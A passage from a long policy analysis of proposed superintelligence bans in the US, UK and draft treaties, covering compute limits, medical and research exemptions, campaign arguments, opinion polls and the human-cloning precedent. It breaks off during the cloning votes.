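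The American limit, 10²⁵ operations, is ten times higher, and the new department's secretary would adjust it every year, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Raising the limit would allow more models of every kind, including medical ones, while lowering it would prohibit models that were lawful the year before.

Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the limit, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Many medical products depend on fine-tuning, which is additional training that adapts a model to a particular job. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose model released in 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The American pause would appear to forbid a hospital from fine-tuning it to write better discharge letters, however small the change.

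The book's treaty would let the hospital go ahead. At the usual estimate of six operations for each parameter and each token (a short piece of text), the hospital could train the model on about four billion tokens before reaching 10²² operations. That is roughly three billion words, far more than it would need for discharge letters. The treaty is therefore the more permissive of the two for hospitals adapting existing models, even though it sets the lower limit on new ones.

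### With permission

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty, an agency decides whether to allow projects above the limits. With a two-thirds vote of its Executive Council, the agency may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe.

A carve-out can create a presumption that the agency will approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, as well as allow larger runs under supervision. The presumption could matter to many more laboratories, because ordinary applications may be slow. A run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes. A developer's government can appeal against excessive delay.

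Every application must include the full training code and an estimate of the compute. Agency staff must also have supervised access to all the training data, with safeguards suited to the data's sensitivity. A developer training a model on patient records would therefore have to let foreign inspectors see them. If the developer refuses, the agency can block the run. The carve-out clause offers easier approval but does not waive these requirements, so even a hospital with a medical exemption might face a conflict between the treaty and its own country's privacy law.

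The clause gives wide discretion to whoever applies it. Article II of the draft defines sixteen terms, including equipment for making AI chips, but not "medical technology". A court or agency could limit the phrase to models that diagnose and treat patients, or extend it to basic biology and hospital billing. The agency may authorise "specific carveouts for activities", which could mean one vote to exempt all medical technology or a separate vote on each kind of project. After a single broad vote, disputes would be about whether a project was medical enough, whereas separate votes would require developers to persuade the council each time.

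The American bill would also require permission, but from a national department and for every advanced system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute such models, and the models would need approval before deployment. A drug company above the 10²⁵ limit would apply to the same department as a chatbot company. The department might give medical projects priority, but the sponsors do not promise this in their press release.

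The release also doesn't mention a medical or research exemption, and neither do the reports in The Standard and HK01. This is weak evidence that the bill has none, since a summary can leave out an exception contained in a definition. Casar's remark about medical breakthroughs is no stronger evidence that an exemption exists, since he may only mean that he expects medical models to stay below the limit. These sources therefore don't establish whether S. 5493 or H.R. 10538 contains an express exemption.

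### Biology models against the limits

The amount of computation used to train existing biology models gives some idea of how often a carve-out would be needed. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about eleven days. Running at full speed throughout, those chips could have performed at most about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations. EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train the largest version of ESM3, its protein-design model.

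Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At six operations per parameter for each letter, that training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2.4 trillion letters and needed about 10²³ operations.

| Model | Training compute | Under the two treaty drafts | Under the American pause |
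|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Below 7.5 × 10²¹ | Free | Below the limit |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About 1.0 × 10²³ | Needs review, no carve-out | Below the limit |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Needs a carve-out | Below the limit |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Needs a carve-out | Below the limit |

The table treats each model as if its developer were training it for the first time under the ban. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using current, safe AI applications, so laboratories that already had ESM3 could presumably go on designing proteins with it. But if they retrained it under the book's treaty, the post-training ceiling would limit them to less than a tenth of the computing used to train the original.

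The British bill isn't in the table because Mondaq and ControlAI describe no computing limit in it. None of these models would be superintelligent under the bill's definition, although their developers might still face controls on chips or other inputs.

ESM3 is only 7 percent over the treaty limit, and its developer could probably have trained a slightly smaller version without losing much. Evo 2 is at more than twice the limit, so it is harder to shrink. If training became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for AI in general, a developer could build an equally good model within the limit after about nine months. Efficiency might improve more slowly in biology, however, and the agreement's own restrictions on algorithm research are meant to slow such gains.

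AlphaFold 2 could move from the free band into the one that needs review if inspectors added its trial runs to the total. Under Article II, a training run can include large searches for good settings if those searches update the model's parameters, and researchers usually train many trial versions before the final one. Even with the trials counted, AlphaFold 2 would be far from needing a carve-out.

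All four models are below the proposed American limit on computing, and even the larger Evo 2 would need about 4.5 times as much to reach it. The ban on precursors threatens them more, because a regulator might decide that a model able to design viral DNA improves the design of biological weapons.

An explicit exemption matters far more for today's specialised biology models under the treaties than under the American bill. The American bill puts more pressure on medical products built from large general-purpose models.

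### Where the proposals stand

Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Casar introduced H.R. 10538 a day later, and the House sent it to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both bills were still in committee in November. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

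The next Congress will be friendlier to the ban. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. Even if every Democrat supported the ban, it would still be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. President Trump could also veto it. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, and the bill would require something close to such licensing.

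The British bill was due to have its second reading, its first general debate, on Friday 13 November 2026. It is unclear whether MPs reached it. Backbenchers' bills share a few hours on certain Fridays, and those low on the list often get no debate. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government had already said a ban was not the right approach.

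No state has taken up either treaty draft, and the 2023 compute cap also remains only a proposal.

The American text may change the most before a vote. In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. Lau and colleagues describe a milder alternative from Representative Lori Trahan, who is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

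A ban aimed only at AI that builds AI might not need a general limit on training compute, and without that limit most medical models would need no exemption. The difficult case would be a drug company whose AI system designs and trains better biology models. Casar would have to decide whether that counts as medical research or as the kind of AI research he wants to stop.

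## How campaigns for and against a ban use medical promise

Few voters or legislators will read a clause about training compute. They are more likely to hear about medical AI from people who want them to support or oppose a ban. Campaigners for a ban promise that people can have cures without superintelligence, while many opponents warn that slowing AI would lead to deaths.

### Cures without superintelligence

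The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short text organised by the Future of Life Institute. Scientists and public figures backed it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It asks for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. The request contains no exemption for medicine, but the organisers offer reassurance in a note above it, writing that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

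Hardin's press release emphasises the contrast more, and some signatories also raise it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants AI tools that help cure diseases and calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also asks for tools to cure diseases. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead writes about how to advance safely towards superintelligence, so he may want it eventually.

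Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, gives the fullest version of the argument in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). He proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. In the chapter on alternatives, "Engineering the future", he describes tool AI as systems with only one or two of those properties. He would give biologists and chemists powerful tools instead of trying to replace them.

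Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has campaigned for tool AI since at least 2024, when the institute's newsletter promoted his talk on the subject. In a later talk, summarised in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, he gave AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples of tool AI and argued that drug discovery doesn't require superintelligence. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said that most people want tools, such as ones for curing cancer, that we can control "by definition".

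Under Tegmark's definition, a model that cured cancer wouldn't be a tool if its makers couldn't control it. The claim that tools are controllable is therefore true by definition, but somebody still has to find out whether a particular medical model is a tool.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, makes a more limited promise. In an interview that California Insider carried, he said countries could ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors while leaving "many benign specialised AI applications" untouched, which allows for some to be affected. Alex Sobel was more optimistic, writing in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that a law aimed at the most powerful systems could let specialised, tool-like AI thrive.

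Put together, the campaigners' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People mostly want practical benefits from AI, such as cures and safer roads.
2. Controllable tools can deliver nearly all of those benefits.
3. A ban on superintelligence would leave the tools lawful.
4. So a ban would cost the public little.

### Cures as a reason for speed

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an influential account of what more capable AI might do for medicine, predicting that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He stressed that he meant AI that could do nearly everything biologists do, including directing the research, rather than a tool for analysing data. He described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Aguirre seems to have this image in mind when he writes that we don't need "a million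 digital geniuses", because millions of talented people could do the work with better tools.

Amodei didn't write the essay as a case against a ban, and in September 2026 he called for AI development to slow down. Others do argue against slowing it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that attempts to slow AI "will cost lives", as California Insider reports. On its podcast, the Center for Humane Technology describes and disputes the reasoning behind this claim, that if superintelligence can cure cancer, anyone who delays it is in effect letting people die.

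A milder version appears in Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026), an opinion piece responding to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Its author warns of delayed diagnoses and notes that by June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI. One of the newest checks heart tracings for signs of an acute heart attack. A ban on superintelligence alone wouldn't apply to such a device. The author also complains that politicians lump medical tools together with general-purpose models, which is close to what the ban's supporters say.

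The same piece cites an OpenAI case study on general-purpose AI in antibiotic discovery. That is a better example for opponents of a ban, since an exemption for narrow medical tools might not cover it. But the model already exists and isn't superintelligent, so a ban would threaten it only through additional rules, such as the American bill's limits on compute and precursors.

It is harder to establish how often companies make this argument to ministers in private. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) counts more than 530 meetings on AI policy between industry and British ministers from late 2024 to late 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. The post declares a conflict of interest, because its two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI. The count shows that companies had plenty of access, but not whether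 they used it to talk about cancer or about other subjects, such as taxes and data centres.

### Where the arguments part

Both sides accept that people want cures. They disagree mainly about how much longer cures would take without superintelligence, and they disagree less than their slogans suggest. Aguirre admits that curing all diseases will take longer without it, and he calls this "a real cost".

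AlphaFold is good evidence for narrow tools. It does little besides predict the shapes of proteins, a problem that had occupied biologists for decades. But knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug. Researchers still have to choose what to target, make a safe molecule and test it on patients, and AlphaFold's success doesn't show that narrow models can speed up those steps as much. OpenAI, which sells general models, published the antibiotic case study. The study may show that a general model helped, but it doesn't show that a narrow one couldn't have done the same.

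Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, disputes the value of superintelligence itself. In the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cancer research more than any shortage of intelligence. If she is right, a superintelligent system would still have to wait for tumours to grow and trials to finish. But this also weakens the campaigners' second premise, because AI tools would face the same delays. Javorsky does see realistic uses for AI in drug development, clinical trials and cutting bureaucracy, a more modest promise than a cure.

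Amodei's essay also lists slow experiments and scarce data as limits, but he expects AI to get around many such limits over time, for example by designing better experiments. Nobody can test this yet, since no superintelligent system exists. The campaigners are also promoting Javorsky's view on social media. *New AI vs cancer essay meme contest* offers $100 gift cards to people who spread her essay's ideas there.

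The third premise, that tools would remain lawful, depends on the text of the ban. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the October statement a "Stop AI" letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. That description fits the statement's wording poorly, but a similar objection is stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill, because its pause could stop hospitals from fine-tuning large existing models.

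Aguirre's category of tools is also much broader than medical AI. It includes clever general-purpose systems that answer questions without acting on their own, though he says systems combining two of the three properties need careful management. A hospital could keep its chatbot under this definition, but a developer can often make such a model autonomous by connecting it to software that lets it act. An exemption this broad would therefore protect more medical uses than a narrow one, but would also give developers more opportunities for relabelling.

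### What a delay could cost

A ban could cost lives and still be worth having. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of all cancer deaths, and a ban would delay this by five years. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so the delay would cost 25 million lives. Suppose the ban also lowers the chance of human extinction by r. With about eight billion people alive, the two effects balance when

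8 billion × r = 25 million

or when r is about 0.3 percent. If the ban reduces the risk by more than that, it saves more lives than it costs, on average.

A medical exemption would reduce the deaths caused by delay, but it might also let dangerous projects through. If exempt tools delivered four-fifths of the benefit on time, the delay would lead to five million deaths instead of 25 million, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.06 percent. If a ban without an exemption cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, or 55 million after subtracting the deaths from delay. A ban with the exemption would save more than that as long as it still cut the risk by more than 0.75 points, or three-quarters as much as the ban without it.

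These numbers are invented, and each side would change them. Opponents of a ban would add other diseases and question whether it reduces the risk at all. Supporters would count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

People may also not want to weigh the choice this way. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that nearly everyone would refuse a flight to an ordinary country if it had a 10 percent chance of crashing, but expects a more mixed response if the plane were going to a world without disease. Aguirre answers that we can wait until superintelligence is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, though that might not persuade a patient with two years to live.

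### Who has backed a ban

The October statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it soon after its release. The count on its website later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* highlights the signatories' political range, from Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute.

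Of the comments in the press release, Moore's and Gordon-Levitt's come closest to showing that medical promise won signatures. Both men volunteered that they wanted tools to cure diseases. But neither said he would have refused to sign otherwise, and campaigns tend to publish comments that suit their message.

By May 2026, 125 lawmakers in Britain had signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 125 in July. The statement praises specialised AI for science and medicine and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but it doesn't explicitly ask for a ban.

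ControlAI's record of recruiting lawmakers suggests other explanations for their support. Its staff briefed lawmakers individually, and lgonza reports that about 48.5 percent of those who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. On its website, ControlAI partly credits thousands of messages from the public, but lgonza estimates that constituents' emails brought in only about five to ten signatures. The lawmakers who declined were given the same sentence about medicine as those who signed, so it can't explain why some signed and others didn't.

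ControlAI's German page makes the contrast in more general terms ("Many AI systems are benign") and shows one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. The British campaign has about a hundred more, but the difference can't simply be credited to its mention of medicine, because ControlAI's work in Germany is at an earlier stage and in a different political system.

Support in Parliament for an actual ban is smaller. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They described superintelligence as a security threat and also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

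Several employees of AI companies who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill also cited the danger of superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", the Los Angeles Times reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Neither mentioned a medical exemption in the remarks quoted.

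Mowshowitz's history suggests that a proposal's scope can affect whether someone supports it. He declined to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he signed the October statement, which he understood as not restricting ordinary AI. He is an imperfect example of an exemption winning support, because he already had strong views on AI risk, he regrets how he reacted to the first letter, and the two proposals differed in much more than their treatment of medicine.

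### Who has refused, and why

Prominent opponents of a ban mostly give reasons that a medical exemption couldn't address. President Trump told the United Nations that he wouldn't stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution and said, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. Sanders believes Trump's main worry is the economic effect of a slowdown.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticized AI companies, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he rejected the bill as its sponsors first described it in early September. He objected that a permanent, unilateral ban would leave the United States behind, and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones. He preferred a proposal by Aguirre that would let narrow tools continue and let stronger systems go ahead once their developers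 had shown an independent authority that the systems were under control. He put the provision for stronger systems in bold, and seems to have cared more about a way out of the ban than about the exemption for tools.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said he would have kept quiet if the October statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The "until proven safe" condition concerned him because he couldn't see how research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had assumed the condition was meant to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. Still, campaigners can evidently misjudge which concessions their critics want, and they could misjudge a medical exemption too.

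The British government comes closest to giving a medical reason, though only in general terms. In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans to regulate superintelligence. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it. She named improvements in healthcare among the opportunities from advanced AI (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The government's later answers put more weight on growth. In February it promised in the Lords to legislate "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and in July it announced a bill on regulation for growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

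All of these remarks came before Sobel introduced his bill. The government later called the bill the wrong approach, but was not reported as saying that it would harm patients. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government also rejected a "kill switch" for AI models in an emergency, so its reluctance extends to measures that have little to do with medical research.

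### The missing medical voices

The groups that a medical exemption ought to attract are hard to find on either side. Hardin names no patient organisation, drug company, hospital or medical association among the statement's signatories. ControlAI's list of supporters includes Rosena Allin-Khan, an MP and emergency doctor; Baroness Cass, a paediatrician; and three former health ministers, Lord Hunt, Earl Howe and Lord Bethell. But they signed as lawmakers, so their support doesn't commit any medical body.

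It isn't clear whether any major medical body has taken a public position on a superintelligence ban. Some may have spoken to officials privately. Others may think a ban has too little chance of passing to be worth a fight, or that it wouldn't affect them. A hospital group that relies on a large AI company's software could also have reasons to stay out.

Doctors who like medical AI could be for or against a superintelligence ban. Townhall cites an American Medical Association survey from March in which 76 percent of physicians saw advantages in using AI for patient care. A doctor who likes having AI write up her notes might support a ban that lets her keep it, or might oppose any ban for fear of losing it.

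## What opinion polls show about bans and medical AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and most also expect it to help medical research. Pollsters usually ask about the two subjects separately, so the answers don't show whether anyone would support a ban because it exempts medicine, though such a ban would seem to give these Americans both things they want.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

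The Future of Life Institute had the firm Bryson Gillette survey 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read definitions of two kinds of AI (Future of Life Institute, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". One example was diagnosing and treating patients as well as specialist doctors do. Superhuman AI meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

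Respondents also read that companies were working on both kinds, that the first might lead to the second within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of extreme risks while supporters expected enormous benefits. On how developers should proceed, their answers fell into these groups:

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
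| Somewhere in between | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The first two rows for superhuman AI add up to 64 percent, the figure the institute publicised. On a separate question, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 12 percent opposed strong regulation.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reported that only 5 percent supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Those were the people who chose "as quickly as possible". Letting companies proceed through normal business processes is arguably closer to the status quo, and including that answer raises the figure for superhuman AI to 16 percent, which is still a small minority.

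The institute campaigns for a ban, so it has an interest in the result, and it published the survey three days before releasing its *Statement on Superintelligence*. However, it asked respondents about benefits as well as risks and encouraged independent researchers to run more studies.

### How the answer changes with the question

Independent pollsters have since found similar unease. An Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64 percent of US adults think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent had said in February that AI was advancing too quickly.

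The two polls differ more on the other answers. In the AP-NORC poll, 27 percent called the pace about right and 8 percent called it too slow, compared with 19 and 2 percent in Pew's. In Pew's poll, 16 percent weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave one of the three main answers. Some people who would otherwise say they aren't sure may pick a moderate answer when a pollster doesn't offer that option.

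The main finding of CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That same month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 percent supported it, including 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans, while 25 percent of all respondents opposed it.

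That proposal would ban superintelligence permanently. Yet when the Future of Life Institute offered "never" as one answer among several, only 30 percent chose it for superhuman AI. The polls differ in their samples, dates and definitions, but people may also support a bill's general direction without wanting everything in it.

The alternative on offer can make an even larger difference. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards.

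Softer wording changes the results too. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated a YouGov question about the six-month pause that an open letter had just called for. Its version mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed with the letter and left out that more than a thousand people had signed it. 51 percent supported the pause, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's versions. The researchers warned that on a subject this unfamiliar, pollsters may be collecting "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked.

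In Britain, where Sobel's bill is before Parliament, about 60 percent of adults polled by YouGov in January 2025 favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, which commissioned the poll, wanted a ban, as did the sponsor of the American survey.

### AI in research and in one's own care

People are more hopeful about AI in medicine than about AI in general, at least when asked about research. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 US adults what effect AI would have over the next ten years. For medical research and discoveries, 57 percent expected a positive effect and 16 percent a negative one. For the US economy, the figures were 19 and 38 percent. In 2025, about two-thirds of Americans told Pew that AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines.

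Americans are warier of AI in their own medical care, and those who hope it will find new drugs may not want it to decide which ones they take. In a Pew survey from late 2022, 60 percent said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Most people had not yet used a chatbot then, but a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) still found Americans divided over AI's effect on health care.

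This suggests that a ban's sponsors would do better to advertise an exemption for medical research than one for medical technology, which could include AI doctors. Yet many people now use AI for their own health without a doctor. In an August report, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 28 percent of US adults cited getting information quickly as a reason, 22 percent low or no cost, and 15 percent help in deciding whether to see a doctor.

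The chatbots people consult about their symptoms are often general-purpose models. A voter who hears that "medical AI" will stay legal may think of these chatbots, while the drafters mean protein models. An exemption for narrow medical models wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot.

### What two majorities leave open

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 percent of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but 57 percent wanted nobody to develop it until it was confirmed to be safe, or ever. Since the same people answered both questions and the two figures add up to 140 percent, at least 40 percent must have given both answers. These respondents wanted the cures but were willing to wait, or to do without this way of getting them. Little else follows from the two majorities.

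By the same arithmetic, between 26 and 43 percent saw curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI and didn't ask for a halt. A medical exemption would presumably be aimed at them. But 70 percent of all respondents also saw faster economic growth as a good reason, and 60 percent said the same of competing with other countries. Exempting cancer research won't win over someone who opposes a ban for fear of falling behind China. The published results don't show how many in this group opposed a halt mainly because of medicine, and it could be nearly all of them or hardly any.

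People can also see drawbacks to a ban and still support it. The University of Maryland presented Americans with arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, then asked whether they favoured it. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against it convincing, including the claim that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties, but 74 percent still favoured the treaty. If opinion on superintelligence is similar, many voters who find the medical case for AI persuasive would support a ban even without an exemption, so adding one would win no extra support from them.

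### A test with two groups

In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute tested a ban against two different alternatives, though the ban was on local data centres. Fifty-seven percent chose the ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38 percent chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with safety requirements, worker retraining and other guardrails. The institute used separate groups of respondents for some questions but didn't report whether it did so here. The survey also varied the alternative to the ban, whereas an exemption changes the ban itself.

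To test whether exempting medical and scientific AI wins support for a superintelligence ban, a pollster would randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. Both groups would read about the same ban, but one would also read that AI for medicine and science would stay legal. The difference in support between the groups would measure how much public support the exemption adds.

An exemption could also reduce support for the ban. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5 percent disagreed. The rest agreed or took no clear side. Those who agreed might dislike a ban with exceptions.

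Some difference between the groups would appear by chance even if the exemption had no effect. If 64 percent support the ban, the standard error of the difference, which is the usual measure of this chance variation, is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0215

or 2.15 percentage points. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, which here means 4.2 points. But if the exemption's true effect were exactly 4.2 points, about half of all such surveys would happen to land below that line and miss it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, it needs to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

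(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.15 ≈ 6.0 points

If an exemption raised support from 64 to 70 percent, the survey would reliably detect the increase. If it raised support only to 67 percent, the survey would miss the increase about seven times in ten. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore not prove that the exemption failed to raise support.

A real survey would probably need more people, because pollsters give extra weight to respondents from hard-to-reach groups, which makes the results less precise. The AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 people has a margin of error of 4.2 points, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. The poll is therefore about as informative as a random sample of 544 people. The Future of Life Institute's stated margin of 2.2 points for 2,000 people doesn't account for this weighting. The table shows how many people each group would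 need for an 80 percent chance of detecting effects of different sizes, if 64 percent support the ban without an exemption.

| True effect of the exemption | People per group, random sample | People per group, if weighting costs as much precision as in the AI Policy Institute's poll |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 360 | 670 |
| 6 points | 1,000 | 1,860 |
| 3 points | 4,000 | 7,400 |
| 2 points | 9,000 | 16,700 |

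If the first version says nothing about medicine, some readers will assume that medical AI stays legal, and the exemption will seem to add little. If it says that the ban covers medical AI, the exemption will look more valuable, but few sponsors would propose such a ban. A third group could read the wording that explicitly covers medical AI, to separate the effect of the exemption from that of the reassurance. Some respondents could also read a critic's warning that companies will exploit the exemption, since voters would hear it in a real campaign.

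Even then, the experiment would measure only people's first reaction to an exemption, before anyone had lived with it.

### Why approval may not become votes

A legislator can ignore a large majority if few people in it will vote on the issue. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, which found that people worried most about immediate technological risks to themselves and their families. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, judged after November's elections that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voters' backlash. That is higher than one might have guessed in 2023, when Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. But a candidate could still avoid an issue that ranks fourth or fifth.

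Several leading Democrats avoided taking a position on Sanders's push to pause AI in August, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centres but declined to comment on Sanders's idea of halting the technology. Representative Ro Khanna backed a pause on building data centres in three states. Both representatives had taken strong positions on data centres, the part of the AI industry that voters can see from their houses. Data for Progress published its poll on the Sanders–Casar proposal a few weeks later, so they didn't yet have that result to reassure them.

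The rules of Congress make it even harder for a popular proposal to become law. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override the veto, as Wiblin notes. A proposal that 68 percent of voters support can easily fall short of those totals.

National polls also count everyone equally, whereas an exemption is meant for particular people. A sample of 1,000 adults will include few cancer researchers or hospital managers, and pollsters can't weight the results to account for a trade association's lobbying. An exemption might therefore raise public support without changing any senator's vote, or win over senators from states with large drug companies while national support stays the same.

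## Votes that turned on a medical or industrial exemption

Polls can only suggest how an exemption would affect a legislature's vote, but two earlier efforts at bans provide evidence from real votes. An exemption for medical research split supporters of a ban on human cloning, and the US Congress passed no ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a much broader exemption for industry and medicine, won the US Senate's approval with the chemical industry's support.

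### Two kinds of cloning

To clone a human embryo, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell. The egg may then start to divide. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a womb to start a pregnancy. In therapeutic cloning, also called research cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory and destroy it by extracting its stem cells. They hoped to use the cells to grow replacement tissue that a patient's immune system wouldn't reject.

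Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and by early 2001 several people claimed to be trying to clone a human baby. *Cloning*, a legislative history from the US National Institutes of Health, counts twelve cloning bills in the Congress of 2001 and 2002. Seven would have banned only reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone in Congress defended. The other five would also have banned cloning human embryos for research.

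### The same House, two versions of a ban

On 31 July 2001, the House of Representatives voted on two versions of a human cloning ban. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, wanted to ban all human cloning. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute that left research cloning lawful. The House rejected Greenwood's version and passed Weldon's, and did the same in February 2003. *Biotech Lobby and Patient Groups Urge Senate to Say Yes* (NRL News, 2002) reports the 2001 votes, and *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* (Center for Genetics and Society) reports the 2003 votes.

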